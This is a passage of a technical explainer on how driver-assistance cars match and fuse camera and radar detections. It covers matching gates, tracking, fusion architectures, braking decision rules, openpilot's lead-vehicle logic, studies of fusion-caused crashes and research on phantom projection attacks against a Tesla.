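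The conversion can also go from the image to a position on the road, using the road-surface method described earlier. Cheng and Cao (2025), in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking*, calculate that in their set-up a half-degree error in the camera's pitch shifts that position by 2.7 to 4.05 metres, and a 5-centimetre error in the camera's height shifts it by about 0.7 metres.

Calibration can also drift. Zhu, Ravindran and colleagues (2025), in *Radar Mounting Angle Estimation in Operational Driving Conditions*, name vibration, collisions and accidents as causes, and warn that a radar error of only 0.05 degrees can substantially distort a car's estimate of its own position. The same error is harmless when matching a single object, since it amounts to 4 centimetres at 47 metres. Their method re-estimates the radar's angle in about 25 seconds of normal driving by comparing the motion the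 radar measures with the car's rate of turn. *RLCNet* (2025), which recalibrates lidar, radar and camera together, reports mean errors below 0.25 degrees. An error of 0.25 degrees would still shift an object 100 metres away by 0.4 metres.

### Matching one camera detection with one radar return

Two measurements of the same object never agree exactly, so the software has to decide how large a difference to accept. The usual method divides the difference by the uncertainty of the measurements. If errors in the two directions are independent, the squared normalised distance, also called the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

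$$d^2=\frac{(x_c-x_r)^2}{\sigma_{x,c}^2+\sigma_{x,r}^2}+\frac{(y_c-y_r)^2}{\sigma_{y,c}^2+\sigma_{y,r}^2}$$

where $x$ is the distance ahead, $y$ the position to the side, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each measurement, and $c$ and $r$ stand for camera and radar. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of true pairs score below 5.99. Software can use that value as a gate and reject any pair that scores higher.

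The numbers in this example are illustrative:

| | Distance ahead (standard deviation) | Position to the side (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 42 m (6 m) | 0.5 m (0.3 m) |
| Radar | 47 m (0.3 m) | 1.2 m (1.5 m) |
| Combined | 47.0 m (0.3 m) | 0.5 m (0.3 m) |

The measurements differ by 5 metres in distance and 0.7 metres to the side, so

$$d^2=\frac{5^2}{36.09}+\frac{0.7^2}{2.34}\approx 0.9$$

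This is well under 5.99, and the software accepts the match. It then combines the measurements, giving each a weight equal to the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x_c/\sigma_{x,c}^2+x_r/\sigma_{x,r}^2}{1/\sigma_{x,c}^2+1/\sigma_{x,r}^2}$$

The radar's distance measurement gets 400 times the weight of the camera's, and the camera's measurement of sideways position gets 25 times the weight of the radar's. The combined estimate therefore stays close to the better measurement in each direction, which is why engineers combine these two sensors.

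Suppose there is also a sign 50 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the side, perhaps above the road or on the outside of a bend. With the same uncertainties, it scores about 1.8, so it would match too. If the radar detects both objects, the software can choose the one with the lower score. But if the camera has reported a pedestrian who isn't there, the sign may be the only candidate. The software then reports a pedestrian at 50.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, which makes the false detection look both confirmed and precise.

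### Loose and tight gates

The gate in this example is an ellipse about 29 metres long and 7.5 metres wide, with an area of about 170 square metres. If clutter is scattered at random with an average of one return per 100 square metres, at least one return falls inside the gate 82% of the time. At one return per 1,000 square metres, the figure is still 16%. In a cluttered place, a match is therefore weak evidence that the camera was right.

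Tightening the gate enough to exclude the sign would also reject about 40% of true matches. Comparing closing speeds helps with moving objects, but a pedestrian standing still has almost the same closing speed as a sign. A better distance estimate from the camera would help more. If its standard deviation were 3 metres instead of 6, the sign would score 7.1 and fail, while the correct return would score 3.0 and pass.

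Dong and colleagues measured how often matching goes wrong in real traffic, where their radar reported dozens of objects at a time, including signs, street lights and bridges. A traditional rule-based method found 73.6% of the true matches, and 89.0% of the matches it made were correct. A neural network found 93.9% of the true matches, and 90.6% of its matches were correct. Its training included a penalty for matches that broke the rule of perspective that the object whose lower edge is lower in the image should be nearer.

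The normalised distance can also favour the wrong track, because a large uncertainty makes the score small. Altendorfer and Wirkert (2015), in *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking*, warn that an uncertain track can "steal" a measurement from a more precise one nearby. For example, a radar return at 47 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres might fall near two tracks, one at 46 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and one at 42 metres with a standard deviation of 6 metres. On normalised distance alone, the nearer track scores 2.9 and the less certain one 0.7, so the less certain one gets the return. Altendorfer and Wirkert add the logarithm of the combined variance to each score. The scores become 1.9 and 4.3, and the nearer track gets the return.

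In simulations with settled tracks, the correction raised the share of correct matches from 79.3% to 81.9% with 10 objects in a 40-by-40-metre square, and from 34.5% to 40.5% with 50. Roads are seldom that crowded, but the results show how quickly matching by position gets worse when objects are close together.

Instead of choosing one measurement, software can update a track with an average of all plausible measurements, weighted by their probability. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this method, called joint probabilistic data association. In the example with the pedestrian and the sign, the weights would be roughly 61% and 39%, assuming one of the two returns is correct. The combined position would be about 48 metres ahead, where there is no object. That error is smaller than the error from choosing the sign, and later measurements can correct it.

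### Updating the track and judging whether the object exists

A track carries information from one measurement to the next. The software predicts the object's current position, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, often using a Kalman filter, which weights the two by their uncertainty much as in the example above. This smooths out random errors but doesn't remove recurring ones, such as wrongly matching the object with the same road sign in every frame. The filter counts each match as new evidence, so its estimated uncertainty falls even though the position is wrong.

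The software must also decide whether a track represents a real object. The simplest way is to count detections and missed updates. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, accept a track only after it appears in three consecutive radar updates, which they say removes the vast majority of ghost targets. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) accepts a track after a single measurement and deletes it only after more than 50 missed updates, or about five seconds. That helps a roadside system follow vehicles that are briefly hidden, but a car using the same rule at 30 metres per second could travel 150 metres before deleting a ghost target.

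Other trackers calculate the probability that a tracked object exists. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) accounts for how likely the object is to have remained in the scene, how likely the sensor is to detect it, and how dense the clutter is. *Environment Perception Framework Fusing Multi-Object Tracking, Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2018), which tracks vehicles with radar and camera, forwards a track only if this probability exceeds a threshold.

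A wrong assumption about the sensor can do serious harm here. In simplified form, if the probability of existence is $r$ and the sensor detects a real object with probability $P_D$, a missing measurement changes $r$ to

$$r'=\frac{r\,(1-P_D)}{1-r\,P_D}$$

Suppose the camera data indicate a 90% probability that a pedestrian is present. If the designers assumed that the radar detects 90% of pedestrians, one missing echo lowers the probability to 47% and a second lowers it to 8%. With the 22% detection rate from the nuScenes recordings, one missing echo hardly matters, as the earlier calculation showed, but ten in a row would lower the probability to 43%. This calculation treats each missing echo as independent evidence, but a person who reflects weakly now will probably still reflect weakly a tenth of a second later, so ten missing echoes are much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

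### Early, middle and late fusion

The steps described so far are called late fusion, or object-level fusion. Each sensor's own detection software produces a list of objects with their positions and often their speeds. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that driver assistance systems still widely used this approach, and Deo and colleagues reported that most carmakers preferred it. Late fusion keeps the sensors' results separate, so the radar's list can contradict the camera's.

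However, the list leaves out the raw sensor data. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Integrating Sensor Data*, the carmaker Rivian says that with late fusion, more than one sensor must detect an object for it to count as valid. According to the article, if the camera reports something the radar hasn't registered, the central computer has no raw data with which to examine the difference. The list looks the same whether the radar discarded a weak echo or received nothing.

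Late fusion can also obscure what each sensor detected if a single tracker receives both lists. Deo and colleagues compared this arrangement with one tracker per sensor, using lidar and a camera. Separate trackers were more accurate but needed more computing power. They also keep a history for each sensor, which would let the software distinguish an object that the depth sensor has just lost from one it never detected.

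Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before object detection. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) describes the common form, in which software projects radar points onto the camera image and a network learns from both together. The network can use weak echoes that a separate radar detector would have discarded. But *CenterFusion* (Nabati and Qi, 2020) notes that early fusion is usually sensitive to misalignment in space or time. Early fusion also produces no separate list of radar objects to compare with the camera's.

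Middle fusion first processes each sensor's data in its own network. Each network outputs features, which are learned numerical descriptions of parts of the scene, and another network detects objects from the combined features. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most recent models use this approach. The radar features influence the result, but they are not a separate decision about whether an object is present.

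Only late fusion therefore produces independent radar detections by default. Designers who choose early or middle fusion can get them by adding a separate radar detector. Mobility Engineering Technology reports growing interest in early fusion from companies including Rivian, the lidar maker Luminar and the software developer LeddarTech. Without a separate radar detector, their systems may become more accurate but lose the cross-check between radar and camera.

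### Networks in which the camera proposes the objects

Many neural fusion models give the camera and radar unequal roles. According to Zhou and colleagues, these models commonly generate possible objects from the camera first, then keep only the radar measurements they can associate with one of those objects.

*CenterFusion*, an early example, finds the centre of each object in the image and estimates the object's distance, size and orientation. It then constructs a frustum from these estimates, the wedge of space that the object could occupy, and keeps the closest radar return inside it. Because the radar's height measurements are unreliable, the software first stretches each return into a vertical pillar. A second stage uses the radar's distance and speed to refine the camera's estimates. CenterFusion's overall nuScenes score was more than 12% higher than that of the best camera-based method.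 Like any other gate, the frustum can include returns from nearby objects if it is large, as Nabati and Qi warn.

The model in *QSRadar* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), designed for trucks, starts with 900 possible objects based on images and earlier detections. In each of six rounds, it takes up to 16 radar points near each object's estimated position, then refines that position before searching again. The search radius is at least 2 metres and grows with the size of the object. In the worked example, the pedestrian's radar return is 5 metres from the camera's estimate, so with the minimum radius the model would find it only after other information had moved the estimate at least 3 metres closer.

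If no radar points fall within the radius, *QSRadar* substitutes a learned value that stands for missing radar data. The missing echo is then one input among many and can't rule out the detection by itself. This makes sense because radar often misses pedestrians, but it also means the system can keep a detection that has no radar support. If the camera proposes nothing near a real obstacle, the obstacle's radar return can't be matched to any detection.

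Some models give radar a larger role. *Control Your Queries* (Wu, Wang and Rottmann, 2026) describes ConFusion, which starts with proposals from the camera, proposals from the radar and a set of learned positions spread around the car. This means radar can introduce an object that the camera missed. The researchers found that with the usual method of exchanging information, each kind of proposal drew mostly on others of its own kind. They added a step that forces the different kinds to interact, and the complete model scored 59.1 for average precision on nuScenes, 1.8 points above the previous best. ConFusion still produces a joint result, with no separate result from radar.

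Akula and colleagues reverse the order. On a modified golf cart, the radar first detects an obstacle within 25 metres, and the software then checks only a small window of the camera image around it. If enough of the window consists of edges, the software treats the obstacle as confirmed. This saves a lot of computing but depends on accurate calibration, which the researchers call the method's largest limitation. There is also the same trade-off between a loose and a strict test. With the threshold they used, the check missed one of 159 obstacles but passed 80 of 158 windows that contained none. A stricter threshold passed only 24 of those windows but missed 29 obstacles.

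With the looser threshold, the cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies and also in all three tests with objects close by but outside its path. The researchers expect a stricter threshold to reduce such false triggers, but objects beside the path have edges too, and an edge check can't determine where an object is. The system has to locate these objects correctly to avoid braking for them.

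## What the car does when its sensors disagree

Akula and colleagues built a golf cart that brakes only when the camera confirms what the radar has found. A car can instead act on a detection from either sensor, follow one sensor whenever the two disagree, or weight each reading by its reliability. It can also respond in stages, for example by warning the driver when one sensor detects an object and braking when both do. The best choice depends on how often each sensor errs, how often they err together, and how much harm each kind of error does.

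### Requiring both sensors or accepting either

Suppose the camera and radar make errors independently, and that the camera misses 1% of real obstacles and the radar misses 10%. When the road is clear, the camera reports an obstacle 2% of the time and the radar 5% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and a real braking system would need far lower false detection rates.

If the car brakes only when both sensors report an object, it brakes for 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%, of obstacles and misses the other 10.9%. On a clear road, it brakes falsely only when both sensors give a false alarm, which happens 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, it misses only the obstacles that both sensors miss, which is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. But on a clear road, the chance that neither sensor gives a false alarm is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, so the car brakes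 falsely the other 6.9% of the time.

| Rule | Missed detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Brake only if both sensors report an object | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an object | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Let the camera decide | 1% | 2% |
| Let the radar decide | 10% | 5% |

A car that requires both sensors to agree misses more obstacles than it would with either one alone. Requiring this radar to confirm this camera's detections cuts false detections to a twentieth, but the car then misses about eleven times as many obstacles as it would with the camera alone. The order of the tests doesn't change these figures, because an obstacle has to pass both.

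A car meets clear road far more often than it meets an obstacle, so the two columns can't be compared directly. Suppose a car meets 1,000 obstacles and a million clear situations. The car that requires agreement misses 109 obstacles and brakes falsely 1,000 times. The car that accepts either report misses one obstacle and brakes falsely 69,000 times, which is about 630 more false brakings for each extra obstacle it detects.

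This helps explain why makers of driver assistance tend to require sensors to agree before the car brakes. An attentive driver will brake for most obstacles the car misses but can do little about a sudden stop the car starts by itself. A driverless car has no driver to brake for what it misses, so its designers have more reason to let it act on a detection from only one sensor.

Some research systems, such as Cheng and Cao's tracker, keep objects that only one sensor has detected. An object that only the camera detected keeps its label and the camera's estimate of its position, while one that only the radar detected has a position but no label. Keeping such objects is less risky in a tracker than in a braking system, because later software can still discard a doubtful object.

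A third sensor would allow a majority vote. If a lidar missed 3% of obstacles and reported a false one 3% of the time, a car that braked when any two of the three sensors agreed would miss about 0.4% of obstacles and brake falsely about 0.3% of the time. Both rates are much lower than the camera's alone, though they still hold only if the sensors' errors are independent.

### When both sensors miss the same obstacle

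The sensors' errors are seldom fully independent. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the miss rates of the camera and the radar, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same obstacle is

$$P_{\text{both}} = p_c\,p_r + \rho\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)\,p_r(1-p_r)}$$

With miss rates of 1% and 10%, the first term is 0.1%. A correlation of 0.1 adds 0.3 percentage points, which quadruples the joint miss rate to about 0.4%. That correlation is substantial because the highest possible value here is only about 0.3, at which the radar would miss every obstacle that the camera misses. At 0.1, the radar misses 40% of the obstacles that the camera misses, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

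A small amount of bad weather can produce that correlation. Suppose that in 2% of driving, heavy rain or spray makes the camera miss 30% of obstacles and the radar 60%. In the other 98%, the camera misses 0.4% and the radar 9%. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each kind of weather. Overall, the camera still misses about 1% of obstacles and the radar about 10%, but about 0.4% of obstacles are missed by both, and about nine in ten of those joint misses happen in the bad weather.

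Correlated errors weaken each rule where it was strongest. With a correlation of 0.1 between the sensors' misses, the car that accepts either report misses 0.4% of obstacles instead of 0.1%. If false detections have the same correlation, the car that requires agreement brakes falsely 0.4% of the time instead of 0.1%. The rules' weak points barely improve. The car that requires agreement misses 10.6% of obstacles instead of 10.9%, and the car that accepts either report brakes falsely 6.6% of the time instead of 6.9%.

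Testing each sensor separately can't reveal this problem, because the individual error rates stay the same. Engineers have to record both sensors on the same obstacles and count the joint misses, which are rare. In 10,000 obstacles, they would expect 10 joint misses if the errors were independent and 40 if the correlation were 0.1. If the recordings contain little bad weather, the count may not differ from the number expected with independent errors.

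### What a missing radar echo proves

The most common question in cross-checking is what to do when the camera reports a pedestrian but the radar receives no echo. For example, a radar might receive an echo for 90% of real pedestrians and for 5% of the camera's false detections, where the echo comes from something else nearby.

First suppose that only one in 1,000 of the camera's confident pedestrian reports is false. Out of a million reports, 999,000 are real and 1,000 are false. The radar gets no echo from 99,900 of the real pedestrians and 950 of the false ones. So even without an echo, the pedestrian is real about 99% of the time. A car that dismissed every report without an echo would ignore about 105 real pedestrians for every false one it rejected.

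If 30% of the camera's reports are false instead, then out of 1,000 reports, 700 are real and 300 are false. The radar gets no echo for 70 of the real ones and 285 of the false ones, so when there is no echo, the report is false about 80% of the time. Only the camera's error rate has changed. When about 9.5% of the camera's reports are false, a report without an echo is equally likely to be real or false.

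On one trip, the same camera might be almost always right on a country road and often wrong on a street full of life-size advertisements, or with low sun on a dirty windscreen. A fixed rule for resolving sensor disagreements can't be right for both, and the car has no measure of its camera's current error rate.

However, the car doesn't need to be sure that a pedestrian is real before it brakes. If $p$ is the probability that the pedestrian is real, $C_M$ the harm from failing to brake for a real pedestrian and $C_F$ the harm from braking for nothing, braking does less harm on average when

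$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$$

In the second example, $p$ is about 20%, so braking is the better choice if failing to brake for a real object is more than about four times as harmful as braking for nothing. Hitting a pedestrian is usually much worse than that, so the car should often brake even when the object probably isn't there. A truck close behind on a motorway would raise $C_F$, the harm from braking for nothing, and a low speed would reduce the harm from either mistake.

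### Weighing reports by confidence

Software can let each sensor's report raise or lower the probability that an object exists, rather than giving one sensor a veto. With the radar above, an echo is 18 times as likely from a real pedestrian as from a false one (90% against 5%), so an echo multiplies the odds that the pedestrian is real by 18. A missing echo divides the odds by 9.5. The car can then brake on one very confident report or on two doubtful ones.

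*Simulating an Autonomous System in CARLA using ROS 2* (2025) describes a simpler approach for a simulated car that detects traffic cones with a camera and lidar. When only one sensor detects a cone, the software keeps the cone but lowers its confidence. Unlike a fixed veto, the software adapts to conditions, giving more weight to the camera in good light and to the lidar in poor light or at longer distances. It also considers how consistently the sensors have detected the cone.

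The weights are only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate them. In the earlier example of a cluttered place, at least one stray return fell inside the matching gate 82% of the time. A matching return there would multiply the odds that the pedestrian was real by only about 1.2, because the radar would probably find a match even if there were no pedestrian. Software that still used a factor of 18 would greatly overestimate those odds.

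A camera's confidence score can mislead in the same way. The score is often high for pictures of people, so weighting the sensors by confidence gives the camera more influence in some cases where it needs correcting. If the picture is on a solid surface, the radar may also receive an echo from that surface. Tesla has argued that disagreement between sensors does more harm than good.

### Warning on one sensor, braking on two

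A false warning does less harm than false braking, so a car can warn on weaker evidence. With the illustrative figures, a car that warns when either sensor reports an obstacle but brakes only when both do fails to warn of 0.1% of obstacles and brakes falsely 0.1% of the time. However, it gives false warnings 6.9% of the time, and the driver has to respond to the 10.8% of obstacles for which the car warns but doesn't brake.

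The Wingman Fusion system from Bendix follows such a rule. If it can't confirm that a stationary object is a vehicle, it warns the driver but doesn't brake. It may fail to confirm a vehicle because of the vehicle's angle, position in the lane, shape or size, or because the vehicle comes into view too late. Low light or poor contrast with the background can also prevent the camera from recognizing a vehicle, which limits braking. The radar may therefore detect a stopped truck clearly at night, yet the system may leave the braking to the driver.

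That lengthens the stopping distance. A truck travelling at 70 mph covers 31 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to the alert, the truck travels another 47 metres before braking starts, and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 98 metres. Bendix also warns that when the difference in speed is high, the system may give little or no alert.

While a car waits for a second sensor to confirm an obstacle, it could brake gently, a response between an alert and an emergency stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when its camera reports a pedestrian, and the radar takes another half second to confirm it. If the car waits and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 21.6 metres. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared during that half second and then at 8, it stops after 18.5 metres. If the radar doesn't confirm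 the pedestrian and the car releases the brakes, it has slowed by only 1.5 metres per second, which a following driver can easily handle.

Scania's system also warns first and brakes harder later, but the steps depend on whether the driver reacts. Designers can combine the two approaches so that the car brakes harder as the evidence grows and the time to collision shrinks.

### How openpilot chooses between camera and radar

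Most carmakers keep their decision rules secret, but comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, is open source. Owners can add it to many existing cars. Its code shows how it chooses the lead, the vehicle ahead that the car should follow or stop behind.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, set out the default rule in openpilot 0.8.5. The camera and radar each provide possible leads, with their distance, sideways position and relative speed. The camera also gives a confidence for each. The software then takes these steps:

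1. If the car is moving at less than 4 metres per second and a radar lead is close, use the closest radar lead.
2. Otherwise, if the camera has no lead with a confidence above 50%, conclude that there is no lead.
3. If the camera does have such a lead and a radar lead matches it, use the best-matching radar lead.
4. If no radar lead matches, use the camera's lead.

Above walking or cycling pace, the software therefore uses the camera to determine whether a vehicle exists, and the radar only to improve the measurements. Under step 4, a missing echo can't overrule a camera detection, which makes sense given how often radar misses things. A strong echo also can't make up for a doubtful camera image, because of step 2. *Radar Tracks*, from the documentation for sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot, describes the same order, in which the software reports no lead car if the camera detects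 nothing.

The low-speed exception makes sense when the harm of a needless stop is compared with the harm of missing a real obstacle. At 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h, stopping for a stray radar return does far less harm than at motorway speed.

### Searching for crashes caused by fusion

Zhong and colleagues built a tool called FusED to find crashes in which one sensor was right but the software used the wrong one. They ran openpilot 0.8.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested both the default rule and a MathWorks method that uses a Kalman filter. They used two roads, a straight local road with a 35 mph limit and a curving highway with a 45 mph limit. Each road had six other vehicles, and the tool could vary their type, speed and lane changes, as well as the weather and light.

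Random scenarios seldom lead to a crash, so FusED used an evolutionary search. It ran ten rounds of 50 scenarios, producing each new round by combining and altering the highest-scoring scenarios from the one before. Scenarios scored higher if the car came close to hitting the vehicle ahead, and also if the fused estimate was often wrong while at least one sensor was right. An estimate counted as wrong if it was off by more than 4 metres in distance, 1 metre to the side or 2.5 metres per second in speed. Across the four combinations of road and fusion method, this search found 23% to 65% more fusion-related crashes than the better of two simpler searches.

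A crash after a fusion mistake might have happened anyway, so the researchers replayed each crash with a different fusion method for the last 2.5 seconds. This method, which they called best-sensor fusion, always used the sensor output closest to the truth. If the car no longer crashed, they attributed the crash to the original fusion method and called it a fusion error.

The comparison works only if nothing but the fusion method changes between runs. Communication delays between the simulator and openpilot could have changed the outcome, so the researchers synchronized the two programs. They then replayed 100 crashes and 100 runs without a crash, using the original fusion method, and all 200 ended the same way as before. This is good evidence that changing the method caused the different outcomes in the comparison.

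FusED found more than 150 fusion errors. In one, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was only 13.5%, so openpilot registered no lead vehicle, accelerated and hit the cyclist. In another, a car collided with a neighbouring vehicle and blocked the road. The radar measured the car's position accurately, but the camera's confidence was 49.9%, just under the threshold, and openpilot drove into it.

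Weighing the evidence would have changed both decisions. If the camera's confidence is a true probability and an echo multiplies the odds by 18, as in the earlier example, the chance of a real obstacle rises from 49.9% to about 95%, and for the cyclist from 13.5% to about 74%. In a cluttered place, where the factor is 1.2, the 49.9% rises only to about 54%. Simulated radar probably produces much less clutter than real radar, so ignoring the radar looks worse in simulation than it would on the road.

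A third crash began with a matching error. The camera overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the radar's measurement of a pickup in the next lane matched that wrong distance better than its measurement of the vehicle ahead. The software used the pickup's measurement, so the car slowed too gently and hit the vehicle ahead. Both measurements came from the radar, so trusting the radar more would not have solved the problem.

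The MathWorks method gives radar a larger role, but it failed differently because it accounted only for vehicles in the car's own lane. When a police car cut in from the right, the radar measured it accurately, but the software ignored that measurement until the police car was in the lane, when it was too late to stop.

Zhong and colleagues rejected the idea of letting the radar overrule the camera, because if the software always chose the nearest radar lead, a slow vehicle in the next lane could hold the car back indefinitely. They instead modified the MathWorks method to include vehicles moving sideways towards the car's path. When they replayed 182 distinct fusion errors with the modified method, the car avoided 137 of the crashes. It avoided 110 of the 130 that had occurred with openpilot's default rule and 27 of the 52 with the original MathWorks method.

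This shows that a practical method, one that doesn't know the truth in advance, could have prevented most of these crashes. But the researchers tested it only on the last few seconds of crashes they had already found. They didn't measure how often it would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, where vehicles often drift towards a lane line without crossing it. The total also can't be used as a crash rate, because FusED was designed to search for crashes.

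### Whether later versions changed the rule

Since then, comma.ai has given more control to its camera model rather than to the radar. *openpilot 0.9.0* introduced an Experimental mode in which the model sets the speed it predicts a human would drive, including slowing for turns and stopping at traffic lights. This largely removes the need to choose which lead vehicle to follow before setting the speed.

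The standard mode, called Chill, kept the older approach. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, from August 2025, it still relied on "a classical lead policy", which comma.ai planned to replace. The company had meanwhile improved the camera's detection of stopped cars. It had been ignoring 78% of low-speed frames when training the model to detect leads, and it reduced that to 52%. Camera detections with higher confidence would pass the 50% test more often, so this could, without any change to the rule, prevent some crashes of the kind that FusED found.

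In *openpilot 0.11*, from March 2026, comma.ai said that its end-to-end system uses the model's separate lead-car output only as a fallback. Drivers testing the new version used Experimental mode more than the older cruise control. The release notes for both versions describe better camera models and training, but no change that would let a radar return overrule a camera that detected nothing.

Owners still have to expect both kinds of error. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that openpilot's cruise control may not work properly when a stationary vehicle is in the lane or another vehicle cuts in closely. It also lists bridges and large metal plates as problems, and says the car may brake when it doesn't need to.

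In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into comma.ai and openpilot. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the five crashes, all into stopped vehicles, killed three people and injured 11 others. Opening an investigation doesn't establish the cause. A camera that misses a stopped car, software that ignores the radar's return and a driver who isn't watching the road could each contribute to such a crash.

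## Whether depth sensors catch pictures and projections

Openpilot keeps a camera's detection of a vehicle even when no radar return matches it. This rule compensates for the radar's frequent misses, but it would also let through a flat object such as a picture of a car. A picture has no body to return an echo, so a depth sensor should expose it, but whether it does depends on what surface the picture is on and what the car does when no echo arrives.

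### What an echo reveals about a picture

A pedestrian projected onto the road is the easiest case for depth sensors to catch, because the camera detects a person where radar or lidar should find nothing standing. Flat art on the road should be just as easy to catch. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that such art made camera-based detectors detect vehicles that didn't exist. Radar detects vehicles more reliably than people, so a missing echo would be stronger evidence of a false detection when the camera detects a vehicle.

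A poster on a wall or a film on a screen is harder to catch, because the surface is solid and returns a real echo from the direction of the pictured person. Radar seldom has enough detail to show that the echo came from a flat panel. In the city recordings described earlier, real pedestrians produced only about two returns each. Lidar produces enough points to show that a panel is flat, but this helps only if the software checks the shape.

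Radar can still expose some of these pictures by their distance. Suppose a poster 20 metres away shows a person 0.85 metres tall. Camera software that assumes a height of 1.7 metres places that person 40 metres away, where the radar detects nothing. With the uncertainties from the earlier matching example, the poster's echo scores about 11, above the gate of 5.99, so the software rejects the match. This check misses a life-size picture because the camera and radar distances agree.

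### The Tesla that braked for a projection

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested a Tesla Model X, a production car with two types of depth sensor, forward radar and ultrasonic. On a closed road, the car braked for a projected pedestrian. *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023), a later article by the team, reports that it slowed from 18 mph to 14. In another test, a Model X with a newer computer stopped in the middle of the road for a stop sign shown on a screen. The first version of the work, by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020), also reported that false images made a car steer into the oncoming lane.

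Accounts of the pedestrian test differ. A WIRED article, republished by Ben-Gurion University as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, reports that the car stopped, but the researchers' figures show only that it slowed by 4 mph. That takes about 0.2 seconds of hard braking or 0.6 seconds of gentle braking. The researchers don't report whether the car then kept braking or released the brakes. If it released them because the radar found nothing, the cross-check worked, but too late to prevent the braking. They also give no success rate over repeated runs with the pedestrian.

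Tesla declined to comment on the first findings. According to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020), its reason was that some of the tests used an "experimental" stop-sign function, which had changed the car's configuration. That is a fair reason not to treat the sign results as typical of customers' cars at the time, but it doesn't obviously apply to the projected pedestrian.

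These cars are now old, and Tesla has since moved to cameras alone, so testing its latest models wouldn't show whether radar catches projections. No one appears to have publicly repeated the projection test on a newer production car with radar. The experiment shows that one car braked for a projection despite having depth sensors, but not how common the problem is today.

### Why the depth sensors didn't prevent it

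On their project page, Nassi and colleagues write that the Tesla "probably" follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating a projection as real even if the radar and ultrasonic sensors don't detect it. This is a guess, because they couldn't inspect the software and Tesla's rule was not public. In an emailed reply quoted by Ben-Gurion University, Tesla didn't explain the rule and wrote only that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was for fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. The researchers answered that many people don't use it that way.

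The guess is plausible because Openpilot's published rule has the same effect for vehicles, and the limits of the sensors give any designer a reason to adopt a similar rule for pedestrians. Radar often receives no echo from a real person, and many systems would discard the echo from someone standing still. A car that waited for radar confirmation would fail to brake for many of these people.

The ultrasonic sensors have a range of only a few metres, so their readings could have contradicted the camera's only at the end of the approach, probably after the car had started braking.

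The researchers' guess leaves out the possibility that the radar received an echo from something else nearby and the software matched it to the projected pedestrian. The car would then have braked because its sensors seemed to agree. As the earlier example of matching showed, such false matches can happen fairly often when the camera's distance estimate is poor. The 2023 article reports the car's behaviour and what its dashboard displayed, but no radar data, so this explanation remains possible.

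Comparing the projection with an emergency-braking test dummy, which reflects radar much as a person does, could help separate these explanations. If a car braked equally early and hard for both in the same place, its radar probably had little influence on the decision. If it braked later or more gently for the projection, the missing echo probably influenced the decision. Radar recordings from both runs would show whether a stray echo had falsely confirmed the projection as an obstacle.

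Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED that a system that ignores whatever its other sensors don't confirm will "probably have some accidents". This risk is highest at night, when projections are also easiest to see. Streetsblog USA (2025) reported that emergency braking failed to detect the dummy about 40% of the time in the AAA night tests mentioned earlier. Suppose a car that brakes on its camera alone avoids 60 of 100 such collisions, and its radar would confirm 90% of the pedestrians. Requiring confirmation would reduce the number avoided to 54. Those six extra collisions have to be weighed against protection from a kind of attack that, according to the researchers in 2020, nobody had yet encountered outside experiments.

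Lidar would greatly reduce the drawbacks of a strict rule, because it detects pedestrians more reliably than radar. Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at Cruise, told WIRED that these attacks wouldn't have worked on most driverless cars, since lidar measures distance regardless of what the image shows. Miller was speaking for a company that used lidar, and the researchers didn't test cars equipped with it. But basic physics supports his claim about the projected pedestrian.

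### Messages on a surface

Miller's argument is weaker for the stop sign. The screen was a solid object, so a depth sensor would have correctly reported something there, but it can't show whether a sign's message is genuine. A real sign is also flat, and the car depends on its camera to read it, as it does for lane lines and traffic lights. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes camera vision as essential for recognizing signs and detecting lanes.

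Lidar does slightly better than radar here because it also measures how strongly a surface reflects its laser, which often distinguishes bright paint from dark asphalt. Light projected onto the road wouldn't change that reflection much, so lidar could in principle expose a projected lane line. It couldn't detect that a real painted line was out of date, for example after roadworks.

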